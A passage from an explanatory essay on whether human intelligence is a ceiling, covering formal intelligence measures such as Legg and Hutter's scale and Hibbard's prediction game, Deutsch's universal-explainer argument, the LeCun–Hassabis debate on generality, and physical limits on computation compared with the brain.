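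Another proposal is to accept only machines that have short translators to and from an ordinary one. Leike and Hutter object that someone still has to choose the ordinary machine. Their own figures suggest that the rule would not exclude every dogmatic prior either. With the numbers used above, seven extra bits are enough to run the ordinary machine's programs on the dogmatic one. The translator in the other direction has to describe the ordinary machine and the favoured policy, but it can also be short if the policy is "do nothing", which takes very little to describe. To favour a person in this way, the translator would have to describe that person's entire behaviour, which would make it enormously long. This is a good reason to discount machines that put people at the top by this method.

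Researchers could also settle the matter by convention. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests agreeing on a "Schelling point" machine, one that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. The machine's design would matter little for the paper's results about prediction, as long as the programs those results require are short. A convention would make scores comparable, but it wouldn't show that the resulting ranking was right.

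*Realism about the external world* (2026) describes a stricter practice of relying only on results that hold for every universal machine. The earlier results about the top of Υ meet this standard, but the human position on the scale depends on which universal machine is used as the reference. The claim that Υ has a top is therefore much safer than any claim about how near people are to it.

Hibbard preferred to base the weights on the world we live in. He proposed environments written in an ordinary programming language and built largely from numerical quantities, because people predict physical events by noticing similarities between situations, and numbers make degrees of similarity easier to express. These weights would probably raise the human score, since people evolved in this world. If the question is whether a machine could outperform people here, they are also more relevant than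 weights that cover every possible program.

### A game with no best player

Hibbard also objected that Υ usually gives difficult environments less weight than easy ones, whereas examiners tend to give more marks for harder questions. In 2011 he proposed a scale based on difficulty, which builds on an earlier result about prediction.

That result comes from Legg's 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, which proves that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence of 0s and 1s. Each digit of the sequence is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier digits, so the predictor gets every digit wrong. A computer can produce this sequence because it can run the predictor. If the predictor randomizes its guesses, the sequence can always use the digit it is less likely to guess, so the predictor does no better than chance.

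The program for this sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor. Legg deduced that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must be about that complex itself. He also showed that such predictors exist for every level of complexity, so a more powerful one is always possible. A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, "always guess 0" eventually succeeds on a million random digits followed by endless zeros. If human behaviour is computable, there is some sequence that a given person would predict wrongly every time, but the same is true of every machine.

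Hibbard's *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* turns this contest into a game between an agent, called the predictor, and its environment, called the evader. In each round, both choose 0 or 1 without seeing the other's choice. The predictor wins if the digits match, and the evader wins if they differ. Both then see the two digits and play again. The predictor passes if it wins every round after some point, so mistakes made while learning do not count against it.

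Evaders with more internal states can be more difficult to predict. An evader with one state can react only to the predictor's last digit, so there are only four: always play 0, always play 1, copy the predictor's last digit, or play its opposite. With two states there are 256 possible tables of rules, and with ten there are about 10²⁶. An agent's intelligence is the largest m for which it passes against every evader with up to m states.

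A predictor can pass any given level by elimination. It keeps a list of all the evaders at that level, plays whatever the first one on the list would play, and crosses off every evader that would have played the wrong digit. Suppose that the list contains the four one-state evaders in the order above, and that the real opponent plays the opposite of the predictor's last digit. (In the first round, the last digit counts as 0.)

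- Round 1: the predictor guesses 0 and sees a 1. It crosses off "always play 0" and "copy".
- Round 2: it guesses 1, which is correct.
- Round 3: it guesses 1 again and sees a 0. It crosses off "always play 1".
- Round 4 onwards: only the real opponent is left on the list, and the predictor wins every round.

Every agent with a finite number of states has a finite score on Hibbard's scale, because an evader can contain a copy of the agent, predict its next digit and play the opposite. The evader needs at most twice as many states as the agent, so an agent with 1,000 states cannot score 2,000. But for every score m, the elimination method gives an agent that scores at least m, so the scale has no top. If the human brain has a finite number of states, some possible agents score a million times higher than any person. On this scale, the human ceiling claim is false and the unboundedness claim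 is true.

This is weak evidence about intelligence in general. The game is a single kind of task, and an agent can do well at it mainly by having a huge memory. The elimination method could reach an extremely high score without being able to hold a conversation or find its way out of a room. Alexander and Hibbard (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, accept that an agent might be poor at this game and very intelligent in other ways. They use it because prediction seems closely related to intelligence and because ability at this game has no upper bound. Given the second reason, it would be circular to use the game to show that intelligence is unbounded, just as it would be to choose tic-tac-toe and use it to show that intelligence has a maximum.

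### Scores beyond every whole number

Hibbard also defined a version of the game for programs without a fixed memory limit. It ranks evaders by how quickly their computing time grows as the game goes on. Alexander and Hibbard point out that all sufficiently strong predictors get a score of infinity in this version. The scale cannot distinguish these predictors, although they are not equally good. An infinite score is therefore not a maximum level of ability, since for any predictor one can build another that learns to predict all the same evaders and at least one more.

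The problem comes partly from using ordinary numbers. Computing times can grow like n, n², n³ and so on, where n is the number of rounds, but nⁿ eventually overtakes all of these. If they had scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on, nⁿ would need a score above every whole number. Alexander and Hibbard proved that no scale of real numbers can keep all growth rates in the right order and also rise past every number.

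One of their solutions uses ordinals, which continue the whole numbers beyond infinity. After all the whole numbers comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω × 2, ω² and ω^ω. On one such scale, n corresponds to ω, n² to ω² and nⁿ to ω^ω. Other solutions sort agents into classes without scoring them, or use number systems that depend on objects of which nobody can write down an explicit example.

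Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, argued that measuring intelligence with ordinary numbers rules out a scenario that seems possible. He imagined a master agent that keeps designing new agents forever, each significantly more intelligent than the last, but deliberately keeps them all less intelligent than itself. If each improvement adds at least one point on a scale of ordinary numbers, some designed agent would eventually pass the master.

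Alexander's own measure applies to an idealised machine that only lists mathematical truths, for ever. The machine's intelligence is the smallest ordinal above all the computable ordinals that it can recognise as computable ordinals. There is no largest computable ordinal, so this scale has no top. Even so, he argues that machines may be unable to climb it by designing their successors. A machine that knows another machine's program, and knows that everything the other asserts is true, can work out an ordinal above all those the other recognises, so it ranks higher. Alexander expects designers to know both things about the machines they design, and so to rank above them, unless several designers contribute parts that they keep secret from one another.

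The proof is sound, but the assumption about designers is doubtful. The developers of a neural network have its code, but they usually have no proof that all its mathematical statements are true. The argument is still a useful reminder that a scale can have no upper limit without including a method for reaching higher levels.

### The same agents on a bounded and an unbounded scale

Υ has an upper bound and Hibbard's finite-state scale does not, but part of this contrast comes from the choice of units. Hutter's formula 1/(1 − I), which gave chess programs ever larger scores as they approached perfect play, never changes the order of two agents, because a higher I always gives a higher result. It does change the distances between them, as three invented agents show:

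| Agent | Original score I | New score 1/(1 − I) |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Machine | 0.9 | 10 |
| Better machine | 0.99 | 100 |

On the original scale, the step from the person to the machine is 0.3, more than three times the step from the machine to the better machine. On the new scale, the second step is twelve times the first. Neither scale is mistaken. If I is the proportion of tasks in which an agent succeeds, the original scale measures success and the new one shows how rare failure is. The better machine succeeds only 10% more often than the machine but fails a tenth as often. The original scale is probably more useful for choosing a quiz partner, but the rate of failure matters more when choosing an autopilot.

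The same method can turn an unbounded scale into a bounded one. Replacing Hibbard's score m with m/(m + 1) puts all scores below 1, but there is still no best agent. The formula 1/(1 − Υ) does not make Υ unbounded, because even AIXI, the highest-scoring agent, scores less than 1. Subtracting each agent's score from AIXI's instead of from 1 solves this problem. Computable agents can then have scores above any given number, but AIXI has no score because the formula would divide by zero.

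If calling intelligence "unbounded" means that its scores can exceed any number, anyone can make the claim true or false by changing the scale. The claim that a better agent is always possible does not depend on the scale, because changing the scale cannot create or remove a best agent. It does depend on how we weight the environments and which agents we include.

To find out how much better than people an agent could be at a particular task, we have to specify the environments and compare results in them. If a machine can find a proof that no person could find in a lifetime, that is true whichever scale we use to measure intelligence.

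## Whether human minds are already fully general

The physicist David Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) argues that people are "universal explainers", meaning that they can in principle understand anything that any mind can understand. Another mind might be faster or remember more, but it could never have an idea that was permanently beyond people. For example, a person with a billion years might find a proof that nobody could find in a lifetime. Deutsch's argument is probably the strongest one in principle for a human ceiling, and it does not depend on how anyone weights environments.

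This ceiling is unusual because Deutsch sees no end to what people can learn. His publisher, Penguin, summarises his view as being that the laws of physics "impose no upper boundary to what we can eventually understand, control, and achieve". People would share the top place with every other universal explainer, and all of them could keep learning forever.

### From universal computers to universal explainers

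In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that can do the work of any other computing machine. It stores a description of the other machine and a record of that machine's current state, then repeatedly looks up the next step and updates the record. This usually takes more time and memory than using the original machine, but it gives the same answers. Universal computers are now so cheap that Deutsch has one in his washing machine, as he remarks in Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. With enough memory and time, that chip could do any calculation that a supercomputer can.

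Deutsch applied this idea to minds in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *David Deutsch – AI, America, Fun, & Bayes*. His argument has a hardware half and a software half. A brain can follow any program one step at a time, so the only limits of its hardware are speed and memory. People can extend both, because if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to think faster too.

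The same argument applies to special-purpose brain parts. If aliens had a brain region for a kind of mathematical insight that people lack, that region would exchange electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain. A device that computed the same signals could therefore do the region's job in a human head. Deutsch told the interviewer Naval Ravikant that aliens could have faster computers with more memory, "but that's it".

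The software half concerns ideas that people might be unable to grasp however much hardware they added. The astronomer Martin Rees thinks such ideas may exist, and that aliens might understand them just as people, but not apes, understand quantum mechanics. Deutsch replies that explanation can reach any idea. In Naval's *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), he contrasts it with biological evolution, which has to move in small steps that each produce a living organism. Evolution could not produce a defence against asteroids that strike once every few million years, because the early steps would bring no benefit. In Deutsch's example, an aircraft engineer can imagine a completely different tail and judge the idea without building all the designs in between.

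The hardware half of the claim has much better support. Deutsch proved that, if quantum theory is true, a universal computer can simulate any physical process. But he told Naval that nobody can prove anything about artificial general intelligence without a theory of what it is. So, as he accepts, his claim that people can reach every explanation is an argument, not a theorem.

Programs can also differ in intelligence when they run on the same universal hardware. The basic learner and the planner in Legg and Hutter's series of agents could run on the same laptop, and the planner would still score higher. Deutsch himself guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone could transfer the program. If so, the large difference between what apes and humans achieve comes from the program, and a better program might exceed the human one by a similar amount.

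Deutsch would answer that apes lack universality, people have it, and no greater generality is possible. But two minds that can both reach every idea may differ greatly in how many bad ideas they try first. Suppose that solving a problem takes 20 steps, and that a mind finds out only at the end whether its choices were right. A mind that considers two plausible ideas at each step has to check at most about a million combinations, while one that considers ten may have to check as many as 10²⁰. The second mind would need hardware about a hundred trillion times faster to keep up, although both can solve the problem in principle.

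### When a late answer is a failure

Legg and Hutter's definition asks whether an agent achieves its goals, and most goals have a deadline. Imagine two universal computers that can run exactly the same programs. The slow one performs a thousand steps a second and the fast one performs a billion. With invented figures for three tasks, and enough memory for both computers, the results are:

| Task | Steps needed | Deadline | Slow computer | Fast computer |
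|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up a bill | 2,000 | 1 minute | 2 seconds | Almost at once |
| Forecast tomorrow's storm | 1 trillion | 12 hours | 32 years | 17 minutes |
| Design a drug for an epidemic | 32 million billion | 2 years | 1 million years | 1 year |

Under Deutsch's argument, the two computers are equal because each can reach every answer the other can. But when they are judged by the goals they achieve, the fast computer succeeds at all three tasks and the slow one at only one. The slow computer's storm forecast, for example, is useless because it arrives 32 years after the storm.

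Υ does not account for computing time, so the two computers would score the same in an environment that paused until each answer arrived. But storms and epidemics continue while an agent calculates, so in such environments the agent is in effect choosing to do nothing until it finishes, and this lowers its reward.

Differences in memory can matter even more. A computer with ten bits of memory has only 1,024 states, so it cannot count past 1,023 however long it runs. In *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that quantitative limits therefore become qualitative ones. A truly universal computer needs unlimited memory, which no brain or machine has.

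Pencil and paper extend a person's memory but do little for speed. If a chess program examines a million positions before each move, and a person needs a minute to work through one position, then doing the program's calculations by hand would take almost two years of nonstop work per move, and about 76 years for a 40-move game. The person could in principle play as well as the program, but would lose every game played with a clock.

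Deutsch would accept all of this. He told Patel that many travelling salesman problems, which ask for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take people longer than the age of the universe to solve. But he separates limits of time and memory from limits on what a computer can compute at all. Both kinds of limit affect whether people achieve their goals, so the claim that human intelligence is an upper limit can be false under Legg and Hutter's definition even if people are universal explainers.

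Deutsch's claim that people can add speed and memory supports human intelligence as an upper limit only if "human" includes any machine that people might build. Someone whose brain ran a million times faster would be far above the level of people today, and Deutsch's argument implies that such a mind is possible.

In Walker's dialogue, the psychologist Pinker pressed Deutsch on this point. Pinker said that a universal computer could do everything a person does, but only in theory and with arbitrary amounts of time and computing power. He also said that much knowledge has to come from experiments such as clinical trials, which take time however fast anyone thinks. Deutsch agreed. The need for experiments reduces the advantage of a fast mind over a slow one. The fast computer in the table might design its drug in a year and then have to wait for the same trials as everyone else.

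Other commenters on LessWrong object that computing an answer is different from understanding it. One says that with unlimited paper and time he could probably work out a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, and still have no grasp of the result. Another says that a young child could learn all the operations of formal logic but would not see how advanced algebra bears on semiconductors. These are good objections to the inference that a universal computer is also a universal explainer. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, however, only results count. When a person wins a slow game of chess by following a program, the skill comes from the program, because any other careful clerk following it would also have won.

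### Truths that may be closed to human minds

Some philosophers believe that human understanding has fixed limits. *Human intelligence*, by the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2019), describes several such views. The linguist Noam Chomsky calls questions that people may never answer "mysteries", and the philosopher Jerry Fodor expected there to be thoughts that people lack the equipment to think. Colin McGinn holds that every kind of mind is closed to certain problems, which he calls "cognitive closure". In his view, people will never understand how the brain produces consciousness, just as dogs will never understand prime numbers, even though consciousness has a natural explanation. All three positions draw on the fact that brains evolved to help animals survive and reproduce, not to reveal the structure of the universe.

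Closure would count against Deutsch's view, but it would not by itself show that any possible mind could surpass human minds. Some other possible mind would also have to be able to grasp the truths that people cannot, because a problem that no possible mind could solve is not evidence of where humans rank.

Boudry and Michael Vlerick note that closure could mean either that people will never discover the correct theory or that they may discover it but never make sense of it. Quantum mechanics may already be an example of the second. Richard Feynman, one of its leading experts, said that nobody understands it, yet it makes extremely accurate predictions and engineers build devices with it. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, a correct theory that baffles everyone can be nearly as useful as one that people find obvious, so being unable to discover a theory is a much greater loss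 than being unable to understand it.

Boudry mainly replies that people extend their minds with tools and with each other. Human eyes cannot see ultraviolet light, but instruments turn it into something they can see. No scientist can picture all the processes in the climate at once, so scientists write equations and use computers to work through them. Scientists also combine their work, so a group can discover things that no member could discover alone. Boudry argues that anyone who declares a problem unsolvable for humans must show why no combination of such aids would ever help. He says McGinn pays little or no attention to these aids.

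He also imagines alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. They would have found small bands of people with no writing, mathematics or scientific instruments, and might have reported that this ape would never learn about bacteria or curved space. They would have been wrong, because humans later learned about both without, in Boudry's view, changing biologically.

The story is a good warning against judging what a species can learn by what it currently knows, but it is much weaker evidence that human intelligence is an upper limit. People took about 40,000 years to get from those bands to modern physics, and a different kind of mind might have taken 400. The tools are also evidence against a limit at the level of the unaided brain.

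Boudry reports that the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with animals. A dog cannot even understand the question of whether there is a largest prime number, whereas people can ask what consciousness is and keep improving the question. This is a reason to expect progress on questions that people can state. There may be other questions that nobody can state, and Boudry accepts that some of these could remain unknown forever. A commenter in the same discussion of Deutsch's ideas points out that if there were something humans could not think of, they could not think of it. Introspection therefore cannot settle whether human thought is universal. People could still notice the effects of such a thought, for example if a machine kept making correct predictions by a method that no expert could follow, even with years of help.

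### Humans as specialists

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, rejects the idea that human intelligence is general. He starts from Legg and Hutter's definition and calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. By that standard, humans are not general if some agent can learn even one task that no human can. His examples include tasks that machines have done, such as estimating what a speaker's face looks like from a voice recording, recovering passwords from the sound of typing, and telling from an image of the retina whether someone smokes. Yampolskiy thinks people are unlikely to learn these tasks without computers, but he reports no attempts to train anyone.

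He also suggests testing whether humans can learn a skill by estimating how fast an average person can take in the material and checking whether they could finish within 120 years, a generous human lifespan. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, for 120 years would read about 16 billion words. A skill that required reading 100 billion words would therefore fail the test, although a computer could process them quickly. Deutsch would call this a lack of speed, but Yampolskiy considers it an inability to learn, which is closer to defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals.

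Two of his other cases depend less on speed. One is a thought experiment by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. A surgeon inserts a device that shuffles, in a fixed random order, the signals that about a million nerve fibres carry from each eye to the brain. No information is lost, but the visual part of the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring points of the image. LeCun expects that even a baby with this device would never learn to see as well as other people. A program that made no assumptions about which inputs were neighbours would learn equally well with or without the shuffling.

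The second case is an experiment on finding routes. People are fairly good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. Changing a computer program to find the longest route instead of the shortest can take only a small edit. This suggests that the human skill depends on particular habits of perception rather than a general ability to plan routes.

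Yampolskiy concludes that intelligence can go far beyond the human level, but only up to the limit of full generality. He equates artificial general intelligence with superintelligence, because an agent that can learn everything learnable cannot extend its range any further. But Legg's earlier result on prediction shows that every computable predictor fails on some sequence that another predictor can learn. Taken literally, Yampolskiy's definition therefore excludes every computer program as well as every person. This contradicts his claim that a buildable machine could be fully general, but is consistent with his argument that humans are not general.

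He also goes too far in claiming that AI is already smarter than any individual if one averages performance across all possible problems. The "no free lunch" results imply that every agent has the same average if all problems are weighted equally. Any other weighting would have to be specified before the claim could be checked.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

In December 2025, two of the best-known people in AI argued publicly about this. The Decoder, in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, reported that LeCun had dismissed the concept on a podcast. He said that human intelligence is highly specialised and that people only have the illusion of being general. His example was chess, which he said people play badly because they cannot explore enough moves or hold enough of them in memory.

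Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he considers a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and large AI models approximately meet this definition. He also found it remarkable that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747.

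LeCun and three co-authors answered him in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They doubt that brains are approximately universal computers, but argue that it would make little difference if they were. People have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and they feel general because they are unaware of the rest. LeCun and his co-authors say that Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by comparison with other people, and that it is no longer particularly hard to write a program that plays far better than he does.

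The point about tiny fractions is correct, but it also applies to machines. A rule that answers yes or no for every setting of 100 on/off switches must cover about 10³⁰ settings, so writing down a typical rule takes about 10³⁰ bits. No brain could store that, and neither could all the world's computers together. If this makes people specialised, it makes every possible machine of ordinary size specialised too, so the argument doesn't show that either is more general. The chess example is much better evidence that intelligence can exceed the human level, because it compares actual results on the same task.

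The paper also rejects Legg and Hutter's definition as "not feasible", on the grounds that no agent with finite resources could perform strongly in every computable environment. This would be a serious problem if engineers had to build such an agent. As a scale, the definition is useful even if no agent can reach the top, just as a thermometer is useful although nothing is infinitely hot.

LeCun and his co-authors prefer the goal of "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks that they cannot. This goal makes sense only if almost every task can be done better than humans do it. They expect much of the improvement to come from specialists, because a system that spreads its resources over unrelated tasks will usually do worse at each one. In their example, the AI that folds proteins should not be the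 one that folds laundry. Each specialist might score low on Legg and Hutter's scale, but a system that passed every task to the right specialist would count as a single agent and score high. The paper allows that specialised parts could work together in this way.

Hassabis's position does not imply that human intelligence is an upper limit either. He attributes Carlsen's imperfect chess to finite memory and limited time to choose a move. A machine of the same general kind with more memory and time could do better. The two men disagree sharply about whether to call people "general", but much less about whether anything could outperform them.

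*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, from the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats generality as a matter of degree. A falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale can dive miles below the sea, but people have gone faster and deeper in vehicles they designed. Their ancestors faced no such engineering problems, so the ability to design these vehicles must come from a broad ability to learn. Deep Blue could play only chess, whereas the methods behind the Go program AlphaGo also worked for chess and Atari games. People are far more general than either program, but they still cannot learn to match the best chess machines under the game's time limits.

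The website illustrates the difference with two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way to places she has never visited and plan around traffic. People seem to learn in Beth's way more than mice do. A mind that could learn this way in subjects where people have to memorise separate facts would, in the same sense, be more general than people. Nobody knows how many subjects would allow this, partly because there is, according to the website, no mature formal theory of generality.

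## Physical and computational limits compared with the human brain

If Deutsch is right, better hardware can improve a mind only by making it faster or giving it more memory. Physics limits both, because computing takes energy and space, and signals take time to travel. If the brain already worked close to these limits, that would be good evidence for the human ceiling claim, since no other machine could have much better hardware. Physicists have calculated several of these limits, so we can compare the brain with them.

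### The minimum cost of erasing a bit

A computer erases a bit when it sets it to 0 regardless of whether it was 0 or 1 before. But the laws that govern individual molecules never turn two different states into the same one, so the information about the old value has to go somewhere. It ends up in the random motion of molecules in the surroundings, as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that the heat for each erased bit is at least

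kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, which is 310 kelvins, this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The human brain uses roughly 20 watts, which at Landauer's limit would be enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

Real components use much more energy than the minimum. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) gives about 10⁻¹⁷ joules for one switching operation in a modern computer, about 3,500 times Landauer's limit at room temperature. Nerve signals use even more. In an insulated nerve fibre, the signal jumps between gaps in the insulation, and *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) cites a 1989 estimate by Ralph Merkle of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per jump, about 1.7 million times the limit.

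Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can calculate without erasing anything. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* gives the example of an operation that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. This erases nothing, because the old value can be recovered from the new one. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could do any calculation using only reversible steps like this. In principle it could recover the energy it put into each step, though in practice it would still have to erase its errors. A colder computer also needs less energy per erasure. At 3 kelvins, near the temperature of deep space, the minimum energy per erasure is about a hundredth of what it is in the brain.

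### Estimates of the brain's computation

Nobody can directly count a brain's calculations, and published estimates differ by a factor of several thousand. Most are given in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, on numbers with many digits. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares four ways of making the estimate. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that published the work, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match human performance.

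Merkle divided 10 watts of usable power by the energy of one jump along a nerve fibre and got 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* puts the brain at about 10¹⁶ calculations a second. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates the brain's maximum at 6.24 × 10¹⁸, which is much higher.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Carlsmith's figure describes the arithmetic a computer would need to do to match a brain, whereas Landauer's limit concerns the bits a device erases, however much it calculates. Converting between them depends on how many bits each operation erases. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* estimates between N and N log N for arithmetic on N-bit numbers, or 64 to 384 bits for the 64-bit numbers that scientific programs often use.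 At that rate, 20 watts at Landauer's limit would allow between 2 × 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ floating-point operations a second, roughly 20,000 to 100,000 times Carlsmith's figure. A reversible computer would have no such conversion rate, because its operations need not erase bits.

The 2025 paper with the highest estimate concludes that the brain is close to the limit. It assumes that each of the brain's 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations per second erases 128 bits, which requires at least 2.37 watts at body temperature. It attributes about 3 watts of the brain's power to computing and communication, and most of the rest to keeping warm and other biological processes. On these figures, the brain's computing and communication use only 1.26 times the minimum power.

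This result depends on treating the brain's operations like high-precision computer arithmetic, and there is little reason to think that neurons work this way. If each operation erased a single bit, the minimum power would be about 0.02 watts, and the brain would use around 160 times as much. *Information thermodynamics* (2024) states that the brain uses far more energy than Landauer's limit requires, which fits better with the energy used by individual nerve signals.

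Even a perfectly efficient brain would have only 20 watts. Today's chips use about 10⁻¹⁷ joules per switching operation, so they would need about 70 kilowatts to match its 7 × 10²¹ operations a second. Moving data around the machine would take more power, but a large data centre can supply a thousand times 70 kilowatts. Landauer's limit therefore gives no reason to think that a machine could not do far more computing than a brain.

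*Watts-Per-Intelligence* notes that brains use orders of magnitude less power than the most capable AI models for comparable levels of intelligence. Legg and Hutter's score ignores energy use, so this efficiency doesn't raise the brain's score. The cost of electricity is not much of an obstacle either. *Information thermodynamics* reports that a supercomputer used about 400,000 watts for a realistic simulation in the Blue Brain Project, a research effort to model brain tissue, which would cost about $40 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

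### The limits for a kilogram of matter

Landauer's limit concerns the energy used in computing. Lloyd asked how fast a computer could run and how much it could store if only the laws of physics limited it. His imaginary "ultimate laptop" has a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre.

A computer's maximum speed depends on its energy. According to quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change to a clearly distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The system can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations a second. Lloyd counts all the energy in a kilogram of matter, about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by E = mc², and gets a limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Splitting the work among more parts doesn't raise the limit, because each part then has less energy and runs more slowly.

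The laptop's memory depends on its entropy, which measures how many distinguishable states it could be in. A system with W possible states can store log₂ W bits. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of matter in a one-litre volume could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

The laptop Lloyd describes would probably never be practical. To use all of its energy and memory, it would have to turn its matter into radiation at around 600 million kelvins, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, correcting the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun.

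Lloyd also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. It would hold about 10²⁵ bits and, at 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second, perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. No one knows how to build this computer either, but it could run without exploding. It would be more than 10²¹ times faster than the highest of the brain estimates above. Lloyd's elementary operations are simpler than floating-point ones, but even if each floating-point operation took a million of them, the computer would still be more than 10¹⁵ times faster.

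The speed of light sets another limit. A signal takes at least 2R/c seconds to cross a computer of radius R, where c is the speed of light. For a computer 10 centimetres wide this is a third of a billionth of a second, during which each bit of the ultimate laptop could flip billions of times. A computer the size of the Earth would need about 0.04 seconds, and one as wide as the Earth's orbit about 17 minutes. The parts of a large computer could work on separate problems in the meantime, but a calculation in which each step depends on the last would gain little from the extra size. This limits how much a mind could improve simply by getting bigger. The brain is far from this limit, though, because even the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at only about 100 metres a second, three million times slower than light.

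These limits don't show how intelligently a kilogram of matter could behave, since a rock has as much energy as a brain of the same mass. But they do rule out one argument that human intelligence is a ceiling, namely that physics leaves little room for better hardware.

### A finite universe and the unboundedness claim

Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* later applied the same limits to all the matter close enough to have influenced us. In a universe of age t, that matter could have performed about (t/t_P)² operations, where t_P is the Planck time, 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. Lloyd estimates about 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits since the Big Bang. The estimate ignores factors of ten or so and assumes the standard Big Bang model. If gravity can also store information, the memory rises to about 10¹²⁰ bits, but physicists have no complete quantum theory of gravity to confirm this.

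An agent in this universe can use only a limited amount of memory, which is a problem for the unboundedness claim that a better agent is always possible. An agent with b bits of memory has at most 2^b different states. If it can also receive only finitely many different signals and take only finitely many different actions, there are only finitely many programs it could be running. At least one of those programs must have the highest score, so among agents with a fixed amount of memory, a better one is not always possible.

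This holds even for Hibbard's prediction game, which mathematically has no best player. His result that an agent with 1,000 states cannot score 2,000 implies that an agent with b bits cannot score 2^(b+1). With 10⁹⁰ bits, the limit is 2^(10⁹⁰ + 1), which is too high to be a practical concern for a designer.

Lloyd's figures also grow with time. As the universe ages, light from more distant matter reaches us, so doubling the age quadruples the number of operations. But if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, this growth is limited, because no signal from beyond a certain horizon will ever reach us. *Emergent biological principles and the computational properties of the universe* calculates a capacity of about 10¹²² bits for the region inside that horizon. A different cosmology might allow more. Under current physics, the claim that intelligence is unbounded is probably false for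 any physical agent, although Leike and Hutter's proof makes it true for computable agents with unlimited time and memory.

### A million times the computing for twenty more switches

Someone could accept all of this and still defend the claim that human intelligence is an upper limit, because a machine might have vastly more computing power than a brain and gain very little from it, as happens with some methods.

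If a lock has n on/off switches and opens for only one setting, trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Each extra switch doubles the work, so 20 extra switches multiply it by 1,048,576. A computer a million times faster can therefore open locks with only about 20 more switches in the same time by this method.

Exhaustive search is even harder to extend in chess, where a player has around 35 possible moves in a typical position. Looking one half-move (a move by one side) further ahead multiplies the work by about 35, and looking four further ahead multiplies it by about 1.5 million. A million times the computing therefore adds a little less than four half-moves to the search.

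Lloyd's limits show how far such methods could ever go. The figures below generously assume that a computer can check one possibility with every operation:

| Computing available | Operations | Switches | Chess half-moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second at Carlsmith's figure for the brain | 10¹⁵ | 49 | 9 |
| One second of a kilogram of ordinary matter | 10⁴⁰ | 132 | 25 |
| One second of the ultimate laptop | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 168 | 32 |
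| The universe since the Big Bang | 10¹²⁰ | 398 | 77 |

Even a computer made from the whole universe could not have finished searching every possible line of play in a chess game with 40 moves per side. A similar limit applies to predicting chaotic systems such as the weather, because forecasters need much more accurate measurements for each extra day they predict.

How much a few extra steps are worth depends on the task, so the last two columns do not measure success. A burglar who has one second to open a lock with 60 switches will almost certainly fail at 10¹⁵ attempts a second, and will certainly succeed at 10⁴⁰. In chess, seeing four half-moves further than an opponent can decide the game. The work required for many tasks also grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ. If a task takes n² operations, a computer that is a million times faster can handle cases a thousand times larger.

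### How better methods change the sum

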